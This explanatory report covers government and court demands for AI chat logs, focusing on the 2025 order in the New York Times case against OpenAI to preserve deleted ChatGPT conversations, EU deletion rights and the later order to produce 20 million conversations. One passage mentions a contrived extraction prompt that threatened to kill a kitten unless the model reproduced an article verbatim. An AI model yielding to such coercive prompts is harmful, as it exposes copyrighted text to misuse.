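# Government and court demands for AI chat logs, and the privacy costs of keeping conversations

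## What chatbot companies record and who can demand it

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on the companies' servers, so the company receives whatever a user types. It ordinarily keeps both the user's messages (prompts) and the model's answers (outputs). A chat log consists of the prompts, the outputs, any attached files, and metadata such as the time of each message.

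Chat logs now appear as evidence in court. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report on Americans whose private conversations became public this way. The newspaper described chatbots as "custodians of a fast-growing trove of intimate data" that police, companies and other opponents in lawsuits can seek. US law governs many of these demands, partly because of how the companies are set up. According to OpenAI's policy on government requests (2026), most of its users deal with a US company, while those in the European Economic Area and Switzerland deal with an Irish one.

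### What a company holds about one user

OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) gives a good idea of the range. Depending on the features someone uses, the company may hold:

- name, contact details, date of birth, login credentials, payment information and past transactions
- prompts and outputs, with any files, images, audio or video the user uploaded
- saved memories, which are details that ChatGPT carries over from one chat to the next
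- the internet (IP) address, browser, device identifiers and time of each request, with a rough location, or a precise one if the user shares it
- contacts from the user's phone, including people who have never used ChatGPT
- browsing data from Atlas, OpenAI's web browser
- data from services the user has connected, such as an email account

Connected services matter more as companies sell AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks for users. In *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*, Abdalla (2026) reports a discussion at the Global Network Initiative, a body of technology companies, academics and civil-society groups. Matt O'Shaughnessy, a technologist at the Center for Democracy & Technology, warned there that an agent connected to email, workplace messaging or a browser may reach private messages, browsing history, screenshots and login credentials. Users may not know how much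 the agent can access. O'Shaughnessy added that companies may also keep what they infer about a user from the conversations.

Anthropic changed its consumer privacy policy in July 2026 with such tasks in mind. Its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lists added detail on what a connected service receives, what Anthropic gets in return, and what information Anthropic collects when it checks a user's age or identity. The new text, which PPC Land quotes, counts "agentic sessions" among a user's interactions with Claude.

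Pfefferkorn (2026), a Stanford scholar who writes on surveillance law, argues that chatbots become more useful as they store more about their users, but that this also exposes users more, because the company's servers then hold a fuller record of their lives.

Still, a government agency cannot demand everything an AI agent can reach. As O'Shaughnessy noted, the company must have collected the data and kept it in a form it can link to a particular user. That link matters most when the demand concerns one person. A litigant who wants a large sample of conversations does not need users' names.

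### One conversation, from typing to deletion

Suppose a tenant connects her Gmail account to ChatGPT, uploads her lease, and asks for help answering an email from her landlord. She also asks for a summary of a newspaper article on eviction. OpenAI receives her prompts and the lease, along with the time and her IP address. ChatGPT retrieves the landlord's email from Gmail and writes its answer, and the conversation stays in her account.

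OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* sets no end date for regular chats on personal accounts, so they remain until the user deletes them. Archiving a chat only hides it. Disconnecting Gmail stops future access, but the data a conversation has already used remains until the user deletes that conversation, according to OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT*.

When she deletes the chat, it disappears from her account immediately, and neither she nor OpenAI's support staff can restore it. OpenAI then schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, so it can exist for up to a month after she can no longer see it. The lease may last longer because ChatGPT can save files separately from the chats that used them. In that case, she has to delete the saved file too.

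OpenAI may keep a chat beyond the 30 days if it has already de-identified the chat (removed details that could show whose it is) and detached it from her account, or if it has security or legal reasons to do so. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* describes a similar policy for Claude, with longer storage for chats that the company's automated safety systems flag. Some business customers have a zero data retention arrangement, under which the provider does not store prompts and outputs after answering, so it has no record of those conversations to hand over if someone later demands them.

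### Retention, preservation, production and release

News reports often use "keep", "hand over" and "disclose" loosely, and four different things can happen to the tenant's chat.

Retention is a company's own practice of keeping data for a set time. Here, the company keeps each chat until the user deletes it, and for up to 30 days afterward.

Preservation is a legal duty to keep data that may serve as evidence. Suppose a newspaper publisher is suing the company for copying its articles. Ten days after the tenant deletes her chat, a judge orders the company to stop erasing conversations. If the company still has her chat, it must now keep it, even though she asked the company to delete it and has no part in the lawsuit. At this stage, nobody outside the company has seen the chat.

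Production means handing data to the other side in a lawsuit, or to an authority that has demanded it. If the judge later orders the company to give the publisher a batch of conversations, hers may be among them. The company might first remove her name and address. The judge might also issue a protective order, which limits who may see evidence and what they may do with it. If the order restricts the batch to the publisher's lawyers and experts, they can read about her trouble with her landlord but the public cannot.

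Anyone could read her chat if a lawyer filed it with the court as an exhibit and the judge refused to keep it sealed.

None of these steps automatically leads to the next. When a court ordered OpenAI to preserve deleted chats in 2025, the company put them in a separate store open only to a small legal and security team. OpenAI wrote in an October 2025 update to *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) that it would not give the newspaper, the court or anyone else the data it still held "at this time". Production was disputed separately, and by November the newspaper was demanding 20 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025).

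In February 2026, a shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight victims and injured 27 people. Victims, their families and the provincial government sued OpenAI in California. OpenAI tried to keep the shooter's ChatGPT conversations confidential, but in December a California judge ordered them released to the public, not only to the parties, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that the judge had most of the redactions removed.

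### Content and non-content data

How hard it is for the US government to get a record depends largely on whether the record is content. In its report on government requests, Anthropic defines content as data such as a user's prompts and the model's responses, and non-content as basic account information such as the user's name and email address. Uploaded files are also content, while login times and payment details are non-content. Saved memories and inferences about a user's health come from what the user wrote, but they have no obvious place in rules that lawmakers designed for messages and subscriber accounts.

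The scheme comes from the Stored Communications Act (SCA), a 1986 statute that limits when certain service providers may disclose users' stored communications. Whether the SCA covers chatbots is disputed, but OpenAI and Anthropic have modelled their published rules on it. Its section on government demands, *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* (18 U.S.C. 2703), generally requires stronger legal process for more sensitive data.

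A subpoena has the lowest legal standard of the three main types of demand. It is a formal demand that usually doesn't require a judge to find probable cause. An agency can use one to get a customer's name, address, session times, length of service, network address, and means of payment, including a card or bank account number. To get other non-content records, the agency needs at least a court order, for which it must offer "specific and articulable facts" showing reasonable grounds to believe that the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation. A warrant has the highest standard. It is a judge's authorisation to search, based on probable cause, and it describes what officers may search and seize.

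The statute requires a warrant for the content of messages that a communication service has stored for 180 days or less. For older messages, and for some material on remote computing services, its text also lets an agency use a subpoena or court order if the agency first notifies the customer. OpenAI's policy is stricter, and in the US the company releases content to law enforcement only in response to a warrant or the equivalent.

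Non-content data, such as a network address and a list of session times, can be enough to identify an anonymous user.

### Who asks, and with what instrument

| Who asks | Instrument | Must a judge approve it first? | What it typically reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent in a lawsuit | Discovery request, or a subpoena if the company is not a party | No, but a judge decides if the company objects | Evidence relevant to the suit |
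| Police and prosecutors | Subpoena | Usually not | Basic account data |
| Police and prosecutors | Court order under section 2703(d) | Yes | Other non-content data |
| Police and prosecutors | Warrant | Yes | Content and non-content data |
| Regulators | Administrative or investigative subpoena | Usually not | Company documents, sometimes account data |
| Intelligence agencies | National Security Letter | No | Limited data on a user's identity |
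| Intelligence agencies | Demand under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act | A special court supervises | Content and non-content data |

Private litigants can demand chat logs through discovery, the stage of a US civil lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. OpenAI's policy on government requests does not cover these demands. Litigants can also ask an opponent directly for the opponent's own chats.

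Regulators have so far mostly sought information about the companies' practices, rather than individual users' chats, such as one person's questions about an illness. In June 2026 New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for material on its advertising, its handling of personal and health data, and its internal policies, according to Wang (2026), in *即将上市之际 OpenAI再收传票*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that draws on the Wall Street Journal. California's attorney general followed with an investigative subpoena about the security of OpenAI's models, Duball reported in October in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

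Other agencies do use administrative subpoenas, which they issue themselves, to target individual users. The Department of Homeland Security sent 21 of them to the discussion site Reddit in the second half of 2025, by Reddit's count. EFF, a digital-rights group that collects such cases, says they typically become public only when a user learns of one and fights it in court, or when a company reports it. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, part of the same department, has withdrawn some after challenges. The SCA does not require the government to tell customers that it has obtained their account records. OpenAI promises to notify users before disclosing their data, unless the law forbids notice or the circumstances are exceptional.

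The public knows least about intelligence demands. OpenAI says in its report on the second half of 2025 that the US government requires companies to report these demands separately and in ranges, so a reader may learn only that a company received between 0 and 99.

In an emergency, police can request data without legal process, and a company may provide it if it believes this is necessary to prevent death or serious injury.

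### The 90-day preservation request

Investigators often learn of an account before they have the evidence for a warrant, and its owner may start deleting records in the meantime. Under Section 2703(f) of the SCA, a government agency can require a provider, without involving a judge, to preserve the records it already has while the agency seeks a court order or other process. The duty lasts 90 days, and a renewed request adds another 90.

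According to the slide *§ 2703(f) Requests to Preserve*, from a 2001 talk, a preservation request covers existing records, whether content or non-content, but not what the user writes afterwards. To read the preserved records, the agency must still meet the usual standard for that kind of data.

OpenAI's policy is to honour preservation requests, which can keep a chat well past the usual 30-day deletion schedule. If an agency sends a request 20 days after a user deletes a chat, and OpenAI has not yet erased it, the chat can survive for about 200 days after deletion. The user may never learn of the request, since OpenAI promises notice only "when circumstances warrant".

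The ACLU, a civil-liberties organisation, objects that Section 2703(f) lets the government seize private data without justification. When police seize something without a warrant for fear of losing it, the Fourth Amendment requires probable cause and a reasonable likelihood that the evidence will otherwise disappear. Section 2703(f) requires neither. Anthropic is right that a preservation request does not itself require it to disclose anything, but this does not fully answer the objection, because the user can no longer delete the data. The objection depends largely on whether preserving a copy that no official has read counts as a seizure.

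### Two demands from 2025 that are easy to confuse

Two separate events brought chat logs to wide attention in 2025, though they are easy to mistake for a single one in which the US government made OpenAI save everyone's conversations and then searched them.

The order to preserve deleted chats came out of a copyright lawsuit. The New York Times and other news publishers asked for it, a magistrate judge granted it, and OpenAI appealed to a district judge. Although a court issued the order, the dispute was between private parties, and no police force or ministry had asked for the data. According to U.S. Courts' *Types of Federal Judges*, magistrate judges issue warrants and, in most districts, handle pretrial motions. District judges appoint them for renewable eight-year terms. District judges themselves are nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, and they supervise civil and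 criminal cases and conduct trials.

In the other event, an executive-branch agency made the demand. Homeland Security Investigations, part of Immigration and Customs Enforcement, obtained a warrant for data on one ChatGPT user in a child-exploitation case. A post at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2025) cites a reporter's description of it as the first known federal warrant to seek user data from OpenAI. Abdalla's account mistakenly puts an undercover FBI officer in the case, but the Stanford post, which draws on the affidavit, and Heise's *Precedent* both name Homeland Security Investigations.

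## Preservation and the 2025 order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

Every party to a US lawsuit has a duty to preserve evidence, even without a court order. Once a company reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must suspend any routine deletion that would destroy relevant documents. Lawyers call this a litigation hold, and they usually cite *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), a Manhattan federal court decision about a bank's missing emails. The company doesn't have to keep everything, but its efforts must be reasonable and in proportion to the needs of the case. Much of the dispute over ChatGPT was about how to apply that standard to a company with tens of billions of stored conversations.

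Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the penalties for losing electronic evidence. It applies when a party should have kept the material, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and cannot restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures to cure the harm, such as barring the party that lost the material from relying on related evidence. The judge may impose the harshest penalties, such as telling jurors to presume that the lost material was unfavourable, only after finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence. In a brief of 23 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote as if the publishers had to prove both harm and intent to get any sanction, which overstates their burden.

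A party risks more once a judge specifically orders it to preserve data, because the judge can penalise disobedience under Rule 37(b) without finding the intent that Rule 37(e) requires for its harshest penalties.

### From the first request to the May order

After the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023, OpenAI continued to delete chats under its usual policies. It told the newspaper's lawyers this in February 2024 and said that keeping all ChatGPT conversations indefinitely would be disproportionate and infeasible. By OpenAI's account, the Times did not object until December 2024. On 13 January 2025 the Times asked for a court order, and OpenAI called the request "extraordinary", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pushes Back on NYT Request to Preserve User Output Data* (2025).

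Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles evidence disputes in the case, discussed the request with the lawyers on 22 January. She asked OpenAI to imagine a ChatGPT user who finds a way around the Times's paywall and gets its articles as output, then hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete all of those searches. "Isn't that directly the problem?" she asked. She later quoted this hypothetical in her *Order* of 16 May 2025.

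Even so, she refused to order "wholesale preservation". She asked whether OpenAI could set apart the chats that users wanted deleted, or anonymise them, and whether any law prevented this. OpenAI pointed to its users' wishes and to privacy laws around the world.

In May the publishers tried again, with a letter alleging that OpenAI had deleted a significant volume of conversations in response to events in the lawsuit. The judge granted the order the next day, before OpenAI had replied. Wang's *Order* of 13 May 2025 required OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". It applied "on a going forward basis", so it did not cover chats that OpenAI had already erased. It did cover chats that OpenAI would otherwise have deleted at a user's request or because a privacy law required it.

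In a letter dated 14 May, OpenAI (2025) asked Judge Wang to reconsider. The company denied that it had deleted anything because of the lawsuit, and later backed the denial with a sworn declaration. Judge Wang turned down the request on 16 May. She wrote that OpenAI had finally answered her January question, since it was now taking steps to comply, but she treated relevance and proportionality as open questions. She had therefore ordered preservation before deciding whether the deleted chats mattered enough to justify it. That sequence made some sense because an erased chat cannot be recovered, whereas OpenAI could delete a preserved one later, but users bore the loss of privacy in the meantime.

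At a hearing on 27 May, the judge stressed that the order was "not forever" and that the data would not become public, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). Two days later, she told the parties to begin sampling recent conversations.

### Which conversations the order covered

According to its court filings, OpenAI preserved the text of both prompts and outputs, even though the phrase "output log data" suggests that it had to keep only ChatGPT's answers. The filings contradict TechRadar's *New judge's ruling makes OpenAI keeping a record of all your ChatGPT*, which reported that users' own words fell outside the order.

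| Product | Did OpenAI have to keep deleted conversations? |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | Yes, including temporary chats |
| API, the service through which developers build OpenAI's models into their own software | Yes, unless the customer had zero data retention |
| API with zero data retention | No, because OpenAI stored nothing |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | No |

The order's wording made no exception for Enterprise, but according to OpenAI, Judge Wang clarified at the 27 May hearing that it was excluded. Large organisations therefore kept deletion rights that individuals and small teams lost. The Times had similar protection for some of its own conversations. It became an OpenAI customer in June 2023 under an agreement that barred OpenAI from logging or retaining them.

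The order included the API, so it extended to people who may never have opened ChatGPT. Developers use the API in tools for legal research, health care, finance and translation, so text typed into these tools could end up in the preserved data.

OpenAI did not publicly notify users for more than three weeks, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*. Until its notice on 5 June, someone could delete a chat about an illness, see it disappear from the screen, and have no reason to think OpenAI was keeping it.

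### The publishers' argument and OpenAI's answers

On 3 June, OpenAI (2025) brought its objections before Sidney Stein, the district judge supervising the case. To justify making OpenAI keep every deleted chat, the publishers needed to show that ChatGPT's outputs were relevant, that deleted chats might differ from the ones OpenAI kept anyway, and that no narrower measure would be enough.

Judge Wang wrote that nobody disputed the relevance of ChatGPT's output logs as a whole. The publishers allege that ChatGPT infringes their copyrights when it reproduces their articles, so a log containing an article could be direct evidence of infringement.

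OpenAI answered that ordinary users do not get articles this way and that the publishers had produced their examples with contrived prompts. One prompt threatened to kill a kitten and start a thermonuclear war unless the model completed an article word for word. The Times's lawyer had conceded that one such exhibit did not show how an average user behaves. OpenAI also pointed to the publishers' estimate that at most 0.006% of the conversations might be relevant.

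OpenAI put the number of conversation records at more than 60 billion. If the estimated percentage held across all of them, about 3.6 million would be relevant. The contrived prompts show that ChatGPT could reproduce articles, but not how often it did so for real users. The logs, which OpenAI had, are the best evidence of that.

The parties disagreed more sharply about whether deleted chats differ from kept ones. The publishers argued that people who used ChatGPT to evade a paywall would be more likely to delete the evidence. OpenAI replied that after five months of argument and 110,000 documents from its files, the publishers had no evidence that infringing users delete more than others. It cited *Griffith v. TikTok* (2024), in which a California federal court found no basis to infer that deleted data differed materially from the sample TikTok had offered.

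OpenAI was right about the evidence. The hypothetical user would also have to know about the lawsuit, or at least worry about copyright, and most people probably delete chats for other reasons. Someone who erases a conversation about a divorce may be less likely than average to have asked for a news article. But OpenAI was erasing the deleted chats, and the publishers could hardly have proved how they differed from other chats without seeing any.

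The theory was weakest for the API. OpenAI removed all API logs on the same schedule, so a developer with something to hide could not "cover their tracks" by deleting individual logs early. Judge Wang still kept the API in the order.

MediaPost's *News Plaintiffs Dig In* reports that the publishers told Judge Stein the preservation order was already narrow, because it was temporary and the data would not leave OpenAI. They also found it odd that a company already keeping tens of billions of conversations would complain about the burden. OpenAI said that full compliance would take months of engineering work, but the cost is redacted in the public copies of its filings.

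OpenAI had proposed instead to preserve the chats of particular accounts if the publishers supplied evidence that those users had generated relevant outputs, and to give the publishers samples to test whether deleted chats differed from retained ones. The publishers rejected the package, which would also have required them to support lifting the order. Sampling was a better idea than preserving particular accounts, which would have helped little because the publishers had no way of knowing who the users were.

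Another option was for OpenAI to search chats for the publishers' articles before deleting them and keep only the matches. The company said this was infeasible. It had run simple text queries on the last 30 days of conversations, but said it could not search even those for all the articles at issue. The publishers now dispute this. In a July 2026 motion, News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that an OpenAI witness, Vincent Monaco, admitted in an April deposition that the company could run such searches, although the key testimony is redacted. If they are right, OpenAI could have searched each deleted chat during the 30 days before erasure and avoided keeping most users' deleted chats.

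### When a sample of kept chats misleads

Neither side could read billions of chats, so both expected to rely on a sample. A random sample of the kept chats accurately represents all chats only if the deleted ones were similar or too few to matter.

Suppose users have 10 million chats, and 1,000 of them contain a copied article, a rate of 10 per 100,000. If everyone deletes a tenth of their chats, 9 million remain, and about 900 of those contain a copied article. The rate is still 10 per 100,000, so the remaining chats are an unbiased sample even though OpenAI has erased a million.

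Now suppose that users delete half of the chats with copied articles, but still a tenth of the rest. That leaves about 500 chats with copied articles among 9 million, or 5.6 per 100,000. Anyone who samples the kept chats will find little more than half the true rate. A larger sample does not correct this, because it comes from the same incomplete pool.

In general, let *d* be the share of all chats that users delete, and let *r* be the rate of copied articles in deleted chats divided by the rate in kept chats. Then:

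true rate = rate in kept chats × [1 + *d* × (*r* − 1)]

The table applies the formula to more made-up values. Each figure is the true rate divided by the rate in the kept chats, so 1.90 means that copying is nearly twice as common as it appears in the sample.

| Share of chats deleted | Copying half as common in deleted chats | Equally common | Twice as common | Ten times as common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
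| 1% | 0.995 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.09 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.90 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 3.70 |

Leaving out deleted chats would cause a serious bias only if users had deleted a large share of their chats and those chats were very different from the ones they kept. The public does not know how large the share is or how different the chats are. OpenAI told the court that users had deleted only a "fraction" of conversations, and the details are redacted in the public filings.

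OpenAI proposed comparing two anonymised random samples, one of the chats it normally keeps and one of those chats mixed with the ones it would normally delete. Mixing them makes any difference between kept and deleted chats harder to see. In the example above, with 100,000 chats in each sample, the publishers would expect to find about 6 copied articles in the first and 10 in the second, a gap that could easily be chance. A sample of 100,000 deleted chats alone would contain about 50 copied articles.

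This also suggests that the order was broader than its purpose required. Judge Wang later described that purpose as finding out whether deleted and kept chats differ materially. A random 1% sample of the deleted chats would probably have been enough, and OpenAI could have erased the rest on schedule. The case for keeping them all is stronger if the publishers want to find as many individual infringing outputs as possible, for example to prove particular acts of copying.

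Even a complete set of deleted chats from mid-2025 would be weak evidence of what users' deleted chats from 2024 contained. The publishers told Judge Stein that after they sued, OpenAI added filters to make ChatGPT less likely to output their articles. If so, the earlier chats could contain more copying. By mid-2025, many users had also learned from news coverage that deletion no longer worked, which may have changed what they typed or deleted. No results comparing deleted and kept chats appear to be public.

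### Users who tried to intervene

The people whose chats were at stake had no part in the lawsuit, and two attempts to include them failed. On 19 May Jason Bramble, who is not a lawyer, filed a motion for the company Spark Innovations, which wanted to protect its trade secrets. Judge Wang denied the motion because a corporation must have a lawyer to appear in federal court.

Aidan Hunt, a ChatGPT user, filed a motion on 6 June without a lawyer. Hunt had learned of the order from an online forum, according to TechRadar. In the motion, Hunt asked Judge Wang to lift the order, or at least to exempt especially private material such as medical and legal conversations. Hunt claimed constitutional and contractual rights in the chats and called the order a "nationwide mass surveillance program".

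Wang's *Order* of 20 June 2025 denied the motion on several grounds. Hunt had not attached the pleading that the rules require. Users' privacy rights were a side issue in a copyright case. The harm Hunt feared depended on a later order to disclose the chats, which nobody had issued. Wang answered the concern about surveillance by writing that "the judiciary is not a law enforcement agency".

She was right about surveillance, but her reasoning on timing is harder to accept. She declined to find Hunt's motion timely, partly because the publishers had described OpenAI's deletions in a court filing in February. Few ChatGPT users follow the filings in a copyright case. Hunt filed 24 days after the order and one day after OpenAI's public notice.

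She also saw no sign that OpenAI could not argue the issue itself. OpenAI did argue hard for deletion, but its interests did not fully match its users'. A defendant benefits when evidence against it disappears, so OpenAI's privacy arguments were easier to discount. Users with their own lawyer could have pressed for the exemptions Hunt wanted, even if those did not suit OpenAI. The motion was also partly right about what would follow, since the court later ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million conversations.

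### Judge Stein's ruling

Judge Stein heard OpenAI's objection on 26 June and denied it the same day, giving his reasons aloud in court (MLex, *US judge declines OpenAI's request to lift chat preservation order*, 2025). He considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data*, 2025).

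A district judge may overturn a magistrate judge's ruling of this kind only if it is clearly wrong or contrary to law. Judge Stein therefore had to decide only whether Judge Wang could reasonably suspect that infringing users delete more than others, not whether they do.

He also suggested that OpenAI's user agreement allowed the company to retain data for a legal process, according to Ars Technica's *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*. This weakens the claim that OpenAI had to break a promise to its users, because the promise always had an exception. But users may not have expected the exception to cover nearly everyone's chats at once.

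### The conflict with European deletion rights

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to erasure. A company must delete someone's personal data on request in several situations, for instance when it no longer needs the data or when the person withdraws the consent it relied on. Violations can bring fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A person in France who deleted a chat in June 2025 could invoke this right even though a judge in New York had ordered OpenAI to keep the chat.

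Article 17 has an exception for data that is necessary for the "establishment, exercise or defence of legal claims". OpenAI was defending itself against legal claims, but it argued in its briefs to the US courts that the deleted chats served no useful purpose in the case. A European user could have cited those briefs to argue that the exception did not cover the chats.

Another exception covers data that a company must keep to meet a legal obligation. The obligation has to come from EU law or the law of a member state, so a US court order does not qualify by itself.

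The GDPR also limits foreign court orders. Under Article 48, a foreign judgment requiring a company to transfer or disclose personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. The company may still send data abroad on other GDPR grounds, including when the transfer is necessary for legal claims. Because Article 48 concerns transfer and disclosure, it applies more clearly to orders to produce data than to orders to preserve it. OpenAI could comply with the May order by leaving the data where it already was, but giving Europeans' chats to the publishers would have directly raised the Article 48 issue.

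In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a foreign law against disclosure does not stop a US court from ordering a party to produce evidence, although judges should weigh the other country's interests. Judge Wang's orders of 13 and 16 May mention privacy laws without analysing them. In *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, Duane Morris lawyers Maatman, Donoho and Ryan conclude that a conflict with privacy law won't by itself excuse a company for deleting potential evidence. They advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion by region or by product.

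In its notice to users, OpenAI raised the question of whether the order violated the GDPR but avoided answering it. The company wrote that it was complying "because we must follow the law" and that the Times's demand did not match its privacy standards. This was a problem for European users because two laws applied and OpenAI had chosen to follow the American one.

### How the duty ended and what OpenAI still had to keep

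The publishers and OpenAI eventually negotiated an agreement, which Judge Wang approved on 9 October 2025. The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the duty to preserve newly deleted chats as of 26 September. OpenAI had to keep the chats it had already preserved, except for those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Maatman and colleagues read that exception as a concession to privacy law.

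If an American deleted a ChatGPT conversation on 1 June 2025, OpenAI would normally have erased it by July, but had to keep it indefinitely. If a German deleted one the same day, OpenAI was not free to erase it until the autumn. For chats that Americans deleted in November, the ordinary 30-day schedule applied again.

OpenAI says the remaining data comes from April to September 2025, although the order dates from May. This is probably because chats deleted in mid-April were still awaiting erasure when Judge Wang issued the order.

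The agreement also requires OpenAI to keep preserving chats from accounts linked to about 90 domains that the publishers chose, wherever the users are. Most of the domains appear to belong to small news sites. The publishers may suspect these sites of using ChatGPT to rewrite their articles, since the Daily News and its sister papers had complained of "pink-slime" news websites. This part of the agreement is much closer to the account-by-account preservation that OpenAI proposed in May.

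Both sides kept their rights under Rule 37(e), so they continued to argue over chats that OpenAI had already erased. In January 2026 the publishers wanted OpenAI to explain how much it had destroyed and whether it could recover any, according to Ars Technica's *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March Judge Wang postponed a decision on sanctions.

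The publishers filed their fullest request on 9 July. They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations or compressed them, making them unsearchable, and that deletions continued after the May 2025 order. They want Judge Wang to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million conversations. They also want the court to find that ChatGPT reproduced their work on a substantial scale, and to tell the jury about the deletions. Steven Lieberman, a lawyer for the Daily News, accused OpenAI of "hiding and destroying evidence" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*).

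The finding they seek would do much more than correct a biased sample, because the court would presume the answer to a question that the missing chats might have settled either way. Evidence that OpenAI disobeyed the order would strengthen their position. Deletions before May 2025 are harder to judge, because the court would have to decide whether following a published privacy policy was a reasonable step. No ruling on the motion appears to have been published by early December 2026.

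## Disclosure in a civil suit and the order to hand over 20 million conversations

The publishers also wanted to examine some of the tens of billions of undeleted chats that OpenAI held. They needed a production order for that, so the parties began to argue about what one side of a lawsuit may demand from the other.

### Relevance and proportionality

Under Rule 26(b)(1) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party can obtain unprivileged material that is relevant to any side's claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. Relevance is easy to show. The publishers may ask for chats that help OpenAI's defence as well as chats that hurt it, because both are relevant.

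Large requests more often fail on proportionality. The rule lists six considerations:

- the importance of the issues at stake
- the amount of money in dispute
- each side's access to the information
- the parties' resources
- how much the material would help to resolve the issues
- whether the burden or expense outweighs the likely benefit

Most of these factors favoured the publishers, since only OpenAI had the logs and it could afford to produce them. OpenAI's best argument concerned the last factor, burden. The list does not mention privacy, so judges usually weigh it as part of that burden. This approach is awkward when the burden falls on people outside the lawsuit, who have nothing to win and cannot settle to avoid it.

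### From 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million

In May 2024 the publishers requested chat logs related to their content, and OpenAI answered that it could not readily search for them. OpenAI (2025) explained in an appeal brief of 10 December that it compresses old conversations and moves them to offline storage, where only a little metadata, such as the date, stays searchable. It would have to decompress billions of chats to find every one that mentions the New York Times. The two sides therefore agreed to work from a sample.

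The publishers and OpenAI disagreed on how many conversations OpenAI should hand over. In May 2025 the publishers proposed more than 1.4 billion. OpenAI offered 20 million in June, and in July the publishers asked Judge Wang to order 120 million. They eventually accepted 20 million but reserved the right to seek more, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

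The publishers estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations would be relevant to their works. The table below shows roughly how many relevant conversations each of the three sample sizes would yield at those rates. The last column is the 95% margin of error for the lower estimate, as a share of the number found.

| Conversations in the sample | Relevant at 0.001% | Relevant at 0.006% | Margin of error |
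|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 14,000 | 84,000 | ±2% |
| 120 million | 1,200 | 7,200 | ±6% |
| 20 million | 200 | 1,200 | ±14% |

The publishers gave up some precision by accepting 20 million conversations, but they could still expect a usable estimate of how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles.

In August they chose nearly 20 million conversations from a list of metadata, and OpenAI began to retrieve and de-identify them. Each is a complete conversation, usually with several prompts and answers. The sample runs from December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out temporary chats, deleted chats and ChatGPT Enterprise, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. Users' choices therefore affected which chats could be included, although Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer quoted by ABA Journal, warned that chats may end up in court "regardless of your privacy settings".

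Accounts differ on what share of OpenAI's retained logs the 20 million conversations represent. Judge Wang's December order put it at less than 0.05%. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) gives 0.5%, which would mean OpenAI held only 4 billion logs. The judge's figure implies at least 40 billion, which fits the "tens of billions" in the court record.

### OpenAI's offer to search the sample itself

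The parties had agreed on a sample but, at least in OpenAI's view, not on what would happen to it. In October 2025 the publishers asked OpenAI to commit to producing the whole sample. OpenAI refused and offered to search it and hand over only the chats that related to the publishers' works. The publishers accused OpenAI of going back on a deal and asked Judge Wang to order full production.

OpenAI filed a detailed version of its offer on 30 October. It would search for chats that contained agreed terms or shared runs of consecutive words with the publishers' articles, the second of which is called n-gram matching. The publishers would get the matching chats and, for the rest, labels from classifiers, which are programs that sort conversations by topic or purpose. They could learn, for example, what share of chats concerned the news without reading someone's questions about a divorce.

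The offer would have kept more than 99.99% of the sample private if the publishers' own estimates were right. Its weakness was that OpenAI would run the searches. A word-matching program misses close paraphrases, and a topic label may be wrong. The publishers would have had trouble finding either error without seeing the chats the program had left out.

In their motion, the publishers objected that the approach raised "work product" concerns because their choice of search terms could reveal their lawyers' strategy. OpenAI answered that both sides had been exchanging search terms throughout the case. The objection was weak, and by OpenAI's account the publishers stopped pressing it. They had better reason to worry about who controlled the searches. *When Chats Become Evidence* (Data Privacy + Security Insider, 2026) explains in its advice to companies that when one party holds the data and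 the search tools, the other cannot confirm that the results are complete.

### The orders of November and December

Judge Wang granted the publishers' motion in a two-page order dated 7 November. She declined to decide whether OpenAI had agreed to produce the whole sample, because she considered full production appropriate either way. She wrote that OpenAI had failed to explain why the protective order and the company's "exhaustive de-identification" did not adequately protect users. She also cited a California case in which a judge had ordered Anthropic to produce a sample of 5 million records.

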